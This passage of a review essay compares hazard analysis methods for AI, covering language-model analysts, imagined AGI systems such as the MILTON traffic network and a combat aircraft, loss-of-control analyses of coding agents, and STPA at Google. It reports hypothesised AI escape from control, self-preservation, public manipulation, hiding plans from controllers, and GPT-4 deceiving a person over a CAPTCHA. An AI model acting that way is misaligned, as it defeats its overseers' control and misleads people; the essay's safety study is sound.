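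The order of the methods also complicates the comparison. The planned timetable gave each method 75 minutes and always put preliminary hazard analysis first and STPA last. By the time participants reached STPA, they had discussed the same system three times, which may have given them ideas, but they were also near the end of a long day.

The participants' comments are more useful than their scores. They said preliminary hazard analysis relies on people who know a system's history, which makes it hard to use on a new system. They struggled to apply FMECA to human-machine interactions. They liked that drawing a control structure helped the group reach a shared understanding. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was sufficient and suggested combining parts of several. They also reviewed comparisons from other industries, keeping 20 of more than 600 papers, and described the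 results as "quite equivocal".

### Language models as analysts

Researchers have begun to run similar tests with language models instead of people. A model can assess thousands of cases, which removes the problem of small samples. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from car industry projects, all about a vehicle that moves or accelerates when it shouldn't. Certified safety engineers had analysed the cases under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles. The researchers gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, descriptions of the driving situation and asked them to identify the hazard, name the people at risk and rate the danger.

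Given three worked examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the hazardous situation. The models also did poorly at assigning the standard's risk classes, which engineers derive from how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The best model scored 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

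Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made many of these judgements worse. The share of cases that they wrongly put in the lowest class, where ordinary quality management is enough, rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that the main errors came from leaving out details of the driving situation and misjudging whether people could keep control. Both problems concern interactions between the car, its driver and its surroundings, which also give rise to emergent hazards.

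Wu and colleagues did not give the same test to engineers working alone, so the scores can't show that the models are worse than people. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, but agreeing on an existing analysis is easier than producing one. Newer models may also do better.

Results for STPA look more favourable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy compared with analyses by engineers and researchers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates an empty slot for each of the four ways each control action could be unsafe. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, but a control action missing from the diagram gets no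 slots. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

Tetteh and colleagues also compared the models' analyses with one another, which measures consistency rather than accuracy. The result depended heavily on how they matched the entries. Their first version of the comparison matched identifiers, so it showed total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. The next version compared the words in each entry. When they switched to a program that compares meanings, measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

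The same difficulty arises in tests with people. One analyst might write "the committee approves a version that exceeds the limits" and another "managers sign off an unsafe model". The two entries have almost no words in common, so someone has to decide whether they describe the same risk. A strict judge would report more misses and false alarms than a lenient one from the same work.

### Risks that the experts missed

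An expert benchmark contains only the risks its authors recognised, so a real hazard they overlooked counts as a false alarm when an analyst finds it. In the Net-HARMS validity study, two of the method's developers prepared the benchmark and other experts reviewed it. Experts who later examined the participants' false alarms concluded that these might be credible risks.

Such errors can change a score considerably. In the worked example, suppose 10 of the analyst's 15 false alarms were real risks that the experts had missed. The analyst would then have 35 hits, 25 misses, 5 false alarms and 45 correct rejections. The hit rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.58, the false alarm rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, and the coefficient would rise from 0.26 to 0.50. The benchmark is most likely to be wrong in this way about emergent hazards, because experts also find them hard to foresee.

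Checking predictions against accident records depends less on expert opinion. When Dallat and colleagues introduced Net-HARMS, they compared its predictions for the outdoor education programme with accident data from the same field, and found that it had identified almost all the risks involved. But an analysis that lists more risks is more likely to do well on this test, and theirs listed well over a thousand, so it would be surprising if it had missed many of the factors in past accidents. Dallat and colleagues were also applying their own method, while most participants in the later trials were new to the methods they used.

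None of these studies tested the methods on AI development. The automated haul trucks and the Uber crash come closest, but they involve machines with a narrow purpose, and both industries have long experience of vehicles hitting people. Experts writing a benchmark for the release of a general-purpose model would have far less experience to draw on, so their list would probably have more gaps. Consistency would also be harder to measure, because the model's use could change between sessions. If a customer connected it to a payment system in that time, an analyst who gave the same answers in both sessions would have missed the effects of that change.

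A developer could run a more relevant test with its own records. It could give analysts only the documents that existed before a past release, then compare the hazards they list with the incidents that followed. The analysts would have to be unaware of those incidents. The test would show whether a method can find hazards that the developer's own experts missed at the time, but it would leave out any harm that nobody had traced to the release.

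## Risk assessments of imagined AGI systems

An AGI system that doesn't exist yet has no incidents to compare with analysts' lists, so a group of human factors researchers, most of them at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, describes a future system in detail, including its goals, the people around it and the information that passes between them. They then analyse this description, which they call an "envisioned world", with methods that safety researchers built for existing systems. Planners in business and space travel also use such descriptions.

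This design can show that a method applies to AGI, at least in theory. It is harder to tell whether the method finds the important hazards, because the researchers have to imagine both the system and what goes wrong with it.

### The review behind the design

McLean, Read and colleagues started from a gap in the literature. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), they searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles on AGI risks. They found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. They kept 11 articles after screening and added five from the bibliographies, for a total of 16.

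Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions, and five used some form of modelling, including one that used fault trees. Two assessed existing risk management or legal standards, and one surveyed people's perceptions. Only three specified what the AGI system would do. The risks they identified fell into six groups: AGI removing itself from human control, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and threats to human existence.

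One of the 16 articles, by Bradley (2020), concerned standards like ISO 31000. According to McLean and colleagues, it compared current risk management standards with the threat of a treacherous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). Bradley judged current risk management incomplete and wanted models that measure a system's intent.

The total is small partly because McLean and colleagues excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where they acknowledge much writing on AGI risk appears. The review therefore shows that little formal modelling had been published in journals, but it does not establish that little existed overall.

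Salmon, Carden and Hancock had already concluded in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* that every category of method in their own discipline, human factors, could contribute to the design of AGI systems, though some would need extending.

### MILTON and its 363 risks

For their 2023 study of road transport, McLean and colleagues imagined an AGI system called the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network (MILTON). An Australian state government owns MILTON and uses it to manage the state's roads in about 2050. The system controls autonomous vehicles, road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but people still drive some of the cars. Its goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

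The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current functions an AGI system could take over. In the other two, they drew a diagram linking MILTON's purposes to the functions and equipment that would serve them. They also used a STAMP control structure of today's Australian road system. Six of the eight authors then met for two days to draw the three networks that EAST-BL requires, and the other two reviewed the result.

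The task network has five tasks, which cover 37 smaller ones: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI system, managing the AGI system, and public relations. The social network has 33 agents, including cyclists, police, insurers, phone apps and MILTON. The information network has 41 kinds of information, such as traffic status, crash data and MILTON's "imagination" (its simulations of possible actions).

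One analyst then broke the links and recorded what would happen if each kind of information didn't get through. This produced 363 risks, 141 between tasks and 222 between agents.

| Category | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
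| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to 488 because a risk can belong to several categories. If MILTON doesn't have the status of connected vehicles, for example, it can't manage them safely or efficiently.

Many of the entries are mundane. For example, if crash data from MILTON doesn't reach vehicle manufacturers, the outcome is "a failure to enhance occupant protection". The entries on human control are more dramatic. If the people managing MILTON fail to communicate its objectives to it, MILTON "may choose to perform its own functions" and escape its operators' control to pursue its own goals.

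McLean and colleagues also used the networks to identify risks that breaking links would not reveal, because these risks could arise even if all the information got through. In their analysis, MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through apps, the media and social media. The researchers realised that it could use the same channels for manipulation, such as a campaign to get human drivers off the roads. It might also lobby governments or influence insurers to raise those drivers' premiums.

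### Problems with counting risks

The number of entries depends on how finely the researchers divided the information. Five of the published entries concern the same link, from MILTON to its controllers, and each covers a different missing item: MILTON's explanations, behaviour, plans, imagined scenarios or awareness. The outcomes are nearly the same, since the controllers end up mistrusting MILTON or unable to control it. If the researchers had treated these items as a single kind of information called "MILTON's reasoning", the five entries would have become one and the 21 risks to human control would have become 17, even though MILTON would be just as dangerous.

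The choice of tasks has a similar effect. McLean and colleagues made public relations one of only five tasks, and 7 of the 15 links between tasks lead to or from it. They then present public relations, with 73 entries, as a risk area that earlier AGI research had missed. The idea is still useful, because people who never hear whether the roads have become safer could turn against MILTON, and the government might then withdraw a system that was working well.

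McLean and colleagues also report as a core finding that missing information would harm MILTON's learning or the improvement of the road system. They assigned 362 of the 363 risks to this group. This is to be expected, since every entry starts with missing information, and they concede that the point may seem obvious.

The counts don't measure importance either. There are 132 efficiency risks and three about self-preservation, but a MILTON that prevented people from switching it off would be worse than many traffic jams. The entries aren't rated for likelihood or severity, so a government couldn't use the list to decide what to fix first.

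It is also unclear how much of the system the analysis covered. McLean and colleagues say their social network includes only interactions with MILTON. There can be at most 64 such links among 33 agents, counting each direction separately, yet they report 546. Perhaps they drew the larger network and broke only MILTON's links, in which case they left at least 482 unexamined. Dangerous interactions could easily arise among these, for example between insurers and vehicle manufacturers. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this gap, along with the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, and say they present only a subset of the potential risks.

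A second author reviewed the analyst's work, and then the rest of the team did. This would catch slips, but colleagues who had helped to draw the networks would tend to overlook the same omissions. A second analyst working independently would have been a better check, because individual analysts' accuracy and consistency were weak to moderate in the controlled tests of EAST-BL. Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues say that no experts on AGI road management exist because, to their knowledge, nobody is building such a system. Nobody is an expert on the whole system, but a traffic engineer, an insurer and an AI developer could each have checked a part of it.

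When Dallat and colleagues introduced Net-HARMS, they could at least compare its predictions with accidents on real outdoor programmes. MILTON is an imagined system and has had no accidents, so nobody can yet use accident records to tell which of its predicted risks are serious dangers and which are impossible.

### The combat aircraft and its broken nodes

The group's other imagined system is an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by AGI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) first analysed it in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, using a method called Work Domain Analysis with Broken Nodes.

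In Work Domain Analysis, analysts draw a system as a hierarchy, with its purposes at the top, followed by the values and priorities it should respect, its functions, and finally its equipment. The nodes above any given node show why the system needs it, and those below show how the system achieves it. In the Broken Nodes version, analysts suppose that a node fails or goes unfulfilled and work out the consequences.

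Breaking nodes in a hierarchy can reveal conflicts that EAST-BL misses, such as the imaginary company's decision to launch a model that everyone knows helps with fraud in Portuguese. In the hierarchy, "win new customers" would be a purpose and "keep fraud low" a value. An analyst who breaks the "keep fraud low" node has to consider a launch that wins customers while fraud rises. Likewise, a combat aircraft could destroy its target while ignoring a limit on civilian deaths, even if it received every message correctly.

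Salmon and colleagues concluded that the most critical risks came not from poor performance but from an AGI system that pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or that became superintelligent, so that people could no longer manage it. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Summoning the demon?* after applying three methods. This agreement adds little evidence, because the same team was studying the same kind of imagined aircraft.

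In the fullest version, *When tomorrow comes* (2024), Salmon and colleagues combined broken nodes with EAST-BL and sorted the risks into five categories:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the system does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** the system's goals conflict with what people want or value.
- **Superintelligence:** the system becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control:** there is too much control rather than too little.
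- **Enfeeblement:** people lose abilities because they depend on the system.

They say that conventional safety management has never encountered goal alignment and superintelligence risks. This is more convincing for superintelligence than for goal alignment. Safety managers have long dealt with people who pursue one goal at the expense of another, as the departments behind the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did when each tried to save money or time. Managers can usually understand such people's reasons, and can retrain or replace them, but they could not count on doing the same with a machine that forms its own goals and outthinks them.

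In ISO's terms, these risks are harder to treat than to identify. Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. For the other risks, they call for work on new controls on developers, within the AGI system and in the wider sociotechnical system. A defence ministry could therefore list "the aircraft pursues the wrong goal" in its risk register but have no proven treatment for it.

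### What the researchers brought with them

The group's 2021 review had already listed unsafe goals and removal from human control, so neither risk was new in the later studies. The review was also a source for MILTON's networks, which include nodes called "threats from AGI" and "AGI awareness". An analyst who breaks links around such nodes will naturally write about loss of control.

If its operators' objectives failed to arrive, an ordinary traffic computer in MILTON's place would probably keep running on its old settings or stop working. EAST-BL would identify the same broken link for either system. The idea that MILTON would choose its own goals comes from a theory about AGI, which may be right but which a broken-links analysis can't test. McLean and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, according to which any sufficiently intelligent agent will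 develop certain sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and preventing its own deactivation. As an early sign of this, they cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test for keeping bots out, by claiming to have impaired vision.

The theory also affects how to read the entries. If a faulty connection keeps MILTON's plans from its controllers, they may lose control, and repairing the connection would help. If MILTON is hiding its plans, the controllers have already lost some control, and a better connection would only carry false information. McLean and colleagues mention both possibilities, but EAST-BL records both as the same missing information.

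The method still added to the literature by turning a general fear that AGI might escape control into a list of what MILTON's controllers would need to see, including its plans, simulations and reasons for its decisions. It also showed who else would need information and from whom. Engineers can work with such requirements more easily than with a warning about human extinction.

Researchers could separate the two contributions by giving the same description of MILTON to safety analysts who know EAST-BL but have read nothing about AGI risk, and to AGI specialists who don't know the method. If only the specialists predicted that MILTON would remove itself from human control, the networks would have contributed little to that idea. If only the safety analysts noticed that vehicle manufacturers need crash data, EAST-BL would have contributed more. Rismani and colleagues recommend that users of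 their own STPA-based method choose deliberately diverse analysts and check their lists against one another, because analysts' values and perspectives affect the results.

### The case for analysing early

McLean and colleagues argue that road transport has been slow to respond to the risks of new technologies such as mobile phones. They expect governments to adopt AGI quickly if it promises to reduce the 1.35 million annual road deaths. A response that waited for accidents would then come only after the system was already in charge of the roads.

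The 2021 review gives a more urgent reason, citing Bostrom's argument that people may have only one chance to manage AGI properly, because a system that redesigns itself could make the original controls ineffective. The group's UniSC project page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, also says that research has to start well before AGI systems arrive, so that there is time to design and test controls.

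If the researchers decide during early analysis that MILTON's controllers need to see its plans, they can add that requirement in a few minutes, whereas rebuilding a working system could take years. But a detailed description of an imagined system can also make one future seem more likely than it is. Derbyshire (2025) points out in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that surprises can go far beyond what people could have conceived from what they knew beforehand. Derbyshire adds that standard risk analysis makes this problem worse by focusing on what people already know and have evidence for.

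An envisioned world partly avoids this problem, since nobody can expect evidence from 2050. Yet MILTON's world looks much like Australia in 2023, with the same insurers, phone apps and levels of government. The researchers could have described several worlds, including one where a private company owned MILTON and one where neighbouring states ran rival systems. Risks that appeared in every world would deserve more attention than those that depended on one set of assumptions.

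### Assumptions that events have overtaken

MILTON's date rests on forecasts from 2011 and 2016 that put the arrival of AGI between 2040 and 2070. Whatever the correct date, analysts can now study capable AI agents that already exist instead of imagining them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents that AI developers already use on their own software.

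This also changes who is in charge. The researchers imagined a government owning an AGI system built for one purpose. The agents that Carlucci and colleagues describe run on general-purpose models, which the companies that build them also use internally. A company may give its staff access to an agent before it has finished testing the model.

Developers have also had more than one chance so far, because they replace models often and can learn from each version before releasing the next. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which concerns a system that can redesign itself. But frequent replacement also creates hazards. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour can change overnight when its model is replaced, while the monitoring is still designed for the old one.

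Part of the imagined combat aircraft now exists. In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled Brontanax, the UK's first autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft, designed for electronic warfare and precision strikes. OECD's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, reports no harm so far. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Enabled Autonomous Combat Drones Raises Future Risks* (2025) covers similar aircraft from General Atomics. Neither company describes its aircraft as AGI, so the superintelligence risks remain hypothetical. But sub-optimal performance and enfeeblement don't depend on general intelligence, so analysts could start looking for them in these aircraft.

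### From an imagined system to a reconstructed one

Some newer work, such as that of Barrett and colleagues on loss of control, remains conceptual. *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint* adapts Rasmussen's model to the problem of giving AGI suitable goals, but doesn't test a method. Carlucci and colleagues get closer to practice. They reconstruct a typical frontier AI company from safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and other public documents, then analyse its internal coding agent in three ways.

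The first step is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks a written description of who controls what for gaps. It reveals about 50 points where the description is incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the description includes someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can restrict it. Such a person may exist inside a real company, so the gap is in what the public can verify.

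In the STPA assessment, an order to stop an agent could come too late because the warning was waiting in a queue or the company's decision procedure was slow. In the FRAM assessment, safeguards could weaken together because the same policies shape the developers' work, the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring. If staff gradually relax those policies to save time and reduce false alarms, all four become less strict at once. Agents also read existing code before they write more, so their mistakes can become part of the standard reviewers use to judge later work.

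These last two hazards are emergent in the strict sense, because examining only the agent or only the reviewer would not reveal them. Most of MILTON's published entries describe a single piece of information that fails to arrive.

Carlucci and colleagues could also reject some of their ideas. They dropped a scenario in which information leaked as a side effect of the agent's work, because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic. McLean and colleagues had no real safeguards to compare with MILTON's risks, and they list no rejected risks.

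The reconstruction still shares some weaknesses with the imagined systems. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards, and they don't rank theirs, because the public record has too little data. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which could have skewed the selection. FRAM is meant for analysing work as people actually do it, but the team had to rely on documents about how the work is supposed to be done. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice. Unlike MILTON's hazards, these can be checked now, but only by someone with access to a developer's monitoring records, permission exceptions and code reviews.

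## Case studies and interviews on real AI systems

Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents when they analysed a frontier AI company's coding agent. Analysts who can talk to a system's developers can also ask how the work is done in practice. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues had some access to the developers of three AI projects, and engineers at Google have used STPA on their own services. Neither group analysed the release of a frontier model, but their work gives a better idea than the studies of imagined systems do of what resources STPA requires and what it reveals.

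### Three projects

The first project is a model from the Netherlands that estimates which premature babies will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening illness, before doctors suspect it. The second, from Canada, is a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error) for setting insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. The third concerns text-to-image models, which some film-makers use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues split each project into three parts, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, and drew a control diagram for each part.

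| Project | Main sources of information | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Conversations with two of the system's developers and a published article | 9 in data preparation, 12 in model development, 12 in clinical use |
| Insulin doses | Regular meetings over several months with two reinforcement learning researchers | 17 in the working device, with no totals for algorithm design or patient care |
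| Text-to-image models | Eight interviews, a workshop with 15 participants, and public documents | 22 in data preparation, 16 in combining the models, 9 in use |

The projects are real, but the analysts had to imagine much of how people would use the systems. The Dutch hospital was running its model without letting doctors act on the predictions, and the insulin algorithm was at the research stage. The text-to-image analysis doesn't cover any particular product. One researcher led all the analyses, checked the hazards with experts and against the literature, and had co-authors review the results. These checks could catch an implausible hazard but would probably miss one that everybody had overlooked.

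### What the analysts found

The sepsis team's training data could include information that exists only because doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the results of tests they ordered. A model trained on that data could learn to recognise the doctors' suspicion instead of the illness. It would do well on old records but give no warning until doctors already suspected sepsis. Machine-learning researchers know this problem as label leakage, so STPA isn't the only way to find it, but any analyst looking for it has to understand how the hospital works.

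The analysis of clinical use identified a hazard that is emergent in the strict sense. A baby might go untreated, even if the model passed an accuracy test and the doctor was competent, because the doctor trusted an imperfect alarm too much or misread it. The hospital's rules also affect the control diagram. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top. If the hospital requires them to use it, the warning system moves above them and the diagram gains a control action, even though the software is the same.

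In the text-to-image project, many of the findings concerned the relationship between two teams. A responsible AI team sets requirements for filtering the training data, and a product team builds the filters. If the responsible AI team has too many reviews, its requirements arrive late and the product team goes ahead with old filters. The product team may also receive no feedback from the classifier that screens finished images, so it can't tell whether its settings suit the current use. Testing the image model alone wouldn't reveal either problem. Rismani and colleagues also suggest that filters for English words could affect how vocabulary changes, a hazard they believe nobody had recognised before.

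The findings on the insulin device are more conventional. The analysts listed seven loss scenarios, including a broken glucose monitor, a damaged pump and a badly designed reward function (the score the algorithm learns to maximise). An FMEA worksheet would probably contain most of these. A few depend on how the parts work together, such as a monitor that takes readings more or less often than expected. The diagram showed that patients had no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the algorithm. STPA seems to have added more where several people or teams shared control than where machines did nearly everything.

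### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues drew on this experience to develop PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that adapts STPA's four steps to AI.

The first step changed most. PHASE asks analysts to consider three kinds of loss: safety-critical losses such as death or injury, performance-related losses such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and sociotechnical losses such as loss of privacy or justice. Analysts also draw the system boundary around a process, such as preparing the training data, instead of around the model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them.

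In the second step, a component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, as the sepsis alarm is. The third step needed little change. The fourth gained a class of loss scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards, for example after retraining. Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA doesn't typically consider this, because analysts have applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. This slightly overstates the difference, since Leveson also tells analysts to expect change and keep checking the controls. The addition is still useful, because it would lead the imaginary company's analysts to ask what happens when version 8 replaces version 7.

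The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One hazard it lists is that the judge misunderstands the prediction. Under Leveson and Thomas's handbook, this is closer to a cause, because a hazard should be a state of the whole system. Calling it a hazard directs attention to the judge from the start, when the problem might be how the software displays the score.

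The three projects don't test the PHASE guideline, because the researchers followed the original STPA steps and wrote PHASE afterwards. They then piloted it with graduate students on an ethics course and at workshops. A pilot like that can reveal confusing instructions, but it can't show whether people find more hazards with PHASE than without it.

General-purpose models are difficult to analyse even with the adapted method. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for analysing a text-to-image model, so they narrowed it to one film-maker preparing a video for a client. Each part of that project took 10 to 12 hours to analyse. If a company's customers used its model in 200 different ways, analysing each use once would take 2,000 to 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The company could save time by grouping similar uses, but it would have to know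 which uses were similar before analysing them.

### A table of causes for loss of control

Barrett and colleagues offer a table that lets analysts reuse some of this work. It lists general reasons why people might lose control of a process that contains AI. Analysts consult it when they write loss scenarios, much as a HAZOP group consults its guide words. An invented row for the imaginary company shows what the main columns contain.

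| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Phase of the life cycle | Operation |
| Hazard | The company is supplying a harmful version |
| Control action | Withdraw the version |
| Type of loss scenario | The committee withdraws it too late |
| Type of cause | Delayed feedback |
| Characteristic of AI behind the cause | The model works faster than people can review its work |

The table has two arrangements. In one, people responsible for a particular system can start from a hazard and find its causes. In the other, regulators can start from a characteristic of AI, such as speed, and see which hazards it contributes to. This may help them choose where to intervene.

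Barrett and colleagues filled in the table by working through the control loop one component at a time. Some of the causes are institutional. For example, a company may operate without suitable safety limits because regulation has fallen behind the technology, or because governments and developers can't agree on how much risk is acceptable.

People also disagree about what "loss of control" means. As Barrett and colleagues note, the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models includes losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. If the company were unable to withdraw its model until a day later, it would arguably have lost control under the first definition but not the second. Some writers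 regard losing control as a harm in itself, so in STPA they would list it as a loss, whereas others would list it as a hazard that might lead to a loss.

The table covers only a single control loop, and only while the system is in operation. Besides harder cases such as multiple agents and self-improving systems, it leaves out:

- the managers and regulators above the people in control
- AI that advises those people or takes over their role
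- interactions between separate systems
- people who deliberately undermine control

Many sociotechnical hazards arise in these places. In the release example, the table would help with the committee's decision to withdraw a model, but not with the chief executive's pressure to keep selling it.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, but they don't compare it with other approaches or claim it is the best. A fair test would compare analysts who use the table with analysts who don't. To support using STPA on AI, Barrett and colleagues cite Mylius (2025), who found that it can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and Ayvali (2025), who applied it during AI development. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, had already proposed it for a language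 model that would answer questions about military planning orders.

### STPA at Google

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, reports that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time and that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions a presenter who spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of critical internal systems.

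The most detailed example concerns software for adding road closures to Google Maps. Its designers wanted it to compare each new list of closures from an outside supplier with the previous list and send any differences to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list. The software sends the closure to the map, but the update fails. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the software finds no difference and never tries again, and Google Maps keeps directing drivers down a closed street.

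In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls asking developers for an hour and a half of their time before they had built their system. Everyone who had looked at the design had approved it, but the session revealed about three gaps. Klein and colleagues estimate that STPA took 26 engineer-hours on this system, whereas fixing such flaws in a working product would have taken months.

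Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed and that the flaw was in the design. This is debatable, because a closure goes missing only if an update fails. An analyst using FMEA or HAZOP could have asked what would happen if an update didn't arrive, and might have found the same flaw. The developers found it using STPA, by asking what the software assumed about the map. STPA clearly improved on the earlier design review, but nobody tried another structured method.

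Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a hazard that Google discovered through an outage. In 2021, a program that trims unused computing quotas received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it sent no warning. The outage, which was significant, began when the new quota took effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss show how STPA leads an analyst from the program's decision to the faulty figures behind it. However, they already knew about the outage, and such scenarios are easier to see in hindsight. They add that Google has used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems.

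Google's engineers have also changed the method. Klein says in the podcast that his team ranks scenarios by how many ways they can occur and, more importantly, by how much it would cost to prevent them. Like Leveson and Thomas, the team avoids probabilities. Snover, another Google engineer, says that nuclear plant designers have to solve every problem STPA finds, but that this doesn't work for commercial software. Ranking by cost helps a company deal with STPA's long lists. But a company that always made the cheapest repairs first might leave a deadly hazard until last because it was expensive to fix, so an AI developer would also need to consider severity.

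All these accounts come from people who use, teach or promote STPA at Google. They report the scenarios that engineers found and fixed, but not how many of those scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many outages later hit the analysed systems. The detailed examples concern maps and computing infrastructure, where engineers can usually say what the correct output is, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose model.

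### Obstacles inside companies

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes introducing each method and then about ten minutes discussing it.

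Participants thought both FMEA and STPA would bring useful structure to their work. FMEA was more familiar, but it didn't prompt them to think systematically about how people would interact with a model. STPA did, and they liked that it starts from what people could lose. Some worried that diagrams of control and feedback would misrepresent social relationships. Others doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined use or with many uses.

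They also named several obstacles in their own companies:

- **Incentives:** companies reward product teams for launches and research teams for publications, and risk assessment can delay both.
- **Authority:** the people who assess a component may have no power to act on what they find, and some companies make ethics reviews optional.
- **Time:** one participant described having a month to build a set of test data.
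- **Expertise:** STPA would require training and closer coordination between teams, and one manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".
- **Knowledge of the system:** one researcher found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system.

The last obstacle is especially serious for STPA, because analysts can't draw a control diagram without that knowledge. Participants also wanted guidance on how far to protect the company's interests rather than those of users and society. The standards' two definitions of risk differ on the same point.

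The evidence about the obstacles is better than the evidence about the methods. Participants dealt with incentives and deadlines every day, but none had expertise in safety engineering, and they received only a five-minute introduction. They also ran out of time to comment properly on loss scenarios. The researchers, four of whom worked at Google, recruited partly through people they knew, so the participants may not be typical of the industry. In an earlier study cited by Rismani and colleagues, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning. They also identified incentives and the pace of development as obstacles.

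Google later ran into some of the same difficulties when it trained its staff. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that engineers found the Mars Polar Lander interesting but couldn't see how it applied to their software. A two-day workshop was too short to teach them how much detail to put in a control diagram. Seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.

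This happened at a company whose senior engineers publicly support STPA. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to choose the method, but it doesn't provide three free days or a reason to delay a launch. Holthaus and colleagues have responded with shorter tutorials and a self-paced course in which engineers start analysing their own systems as they learn.

### Help from language models

Automation might reduce the time and expertise needed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, proposes that language models carry out parts of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. It also argues that developers could have anticipated many apparently unforeseen problems. An example shows how the process would work, but the paper doesn't measure how much time developers would save or how many hazards they would miss. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' tests are better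 evidence that models can do such work accurately.

A language model can quickly apply the four types of unsafe control action to a finished diagram, but it is less able to supply the facts about a company that the diagram depends on. In the text-to-image project, it mattered that the responsible AI team could fall behind on its reviews and that the product team might get no feedback on finished images. A language model could suggest both possibilities, since they are common in large organisations, but someone would still have to ask the teams whether they were true. People would also have more to check if the model suggested 180 unsafe control actions where a person would have listed 50.

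If a developer used its own model to analyse the risks of releasing that model, the analysis might miss the same hazards that the model fails to handle in use. Using another company's model, or having people draw up their own list of hazards first, would provide some protection.

### Hazards that the analysts missed

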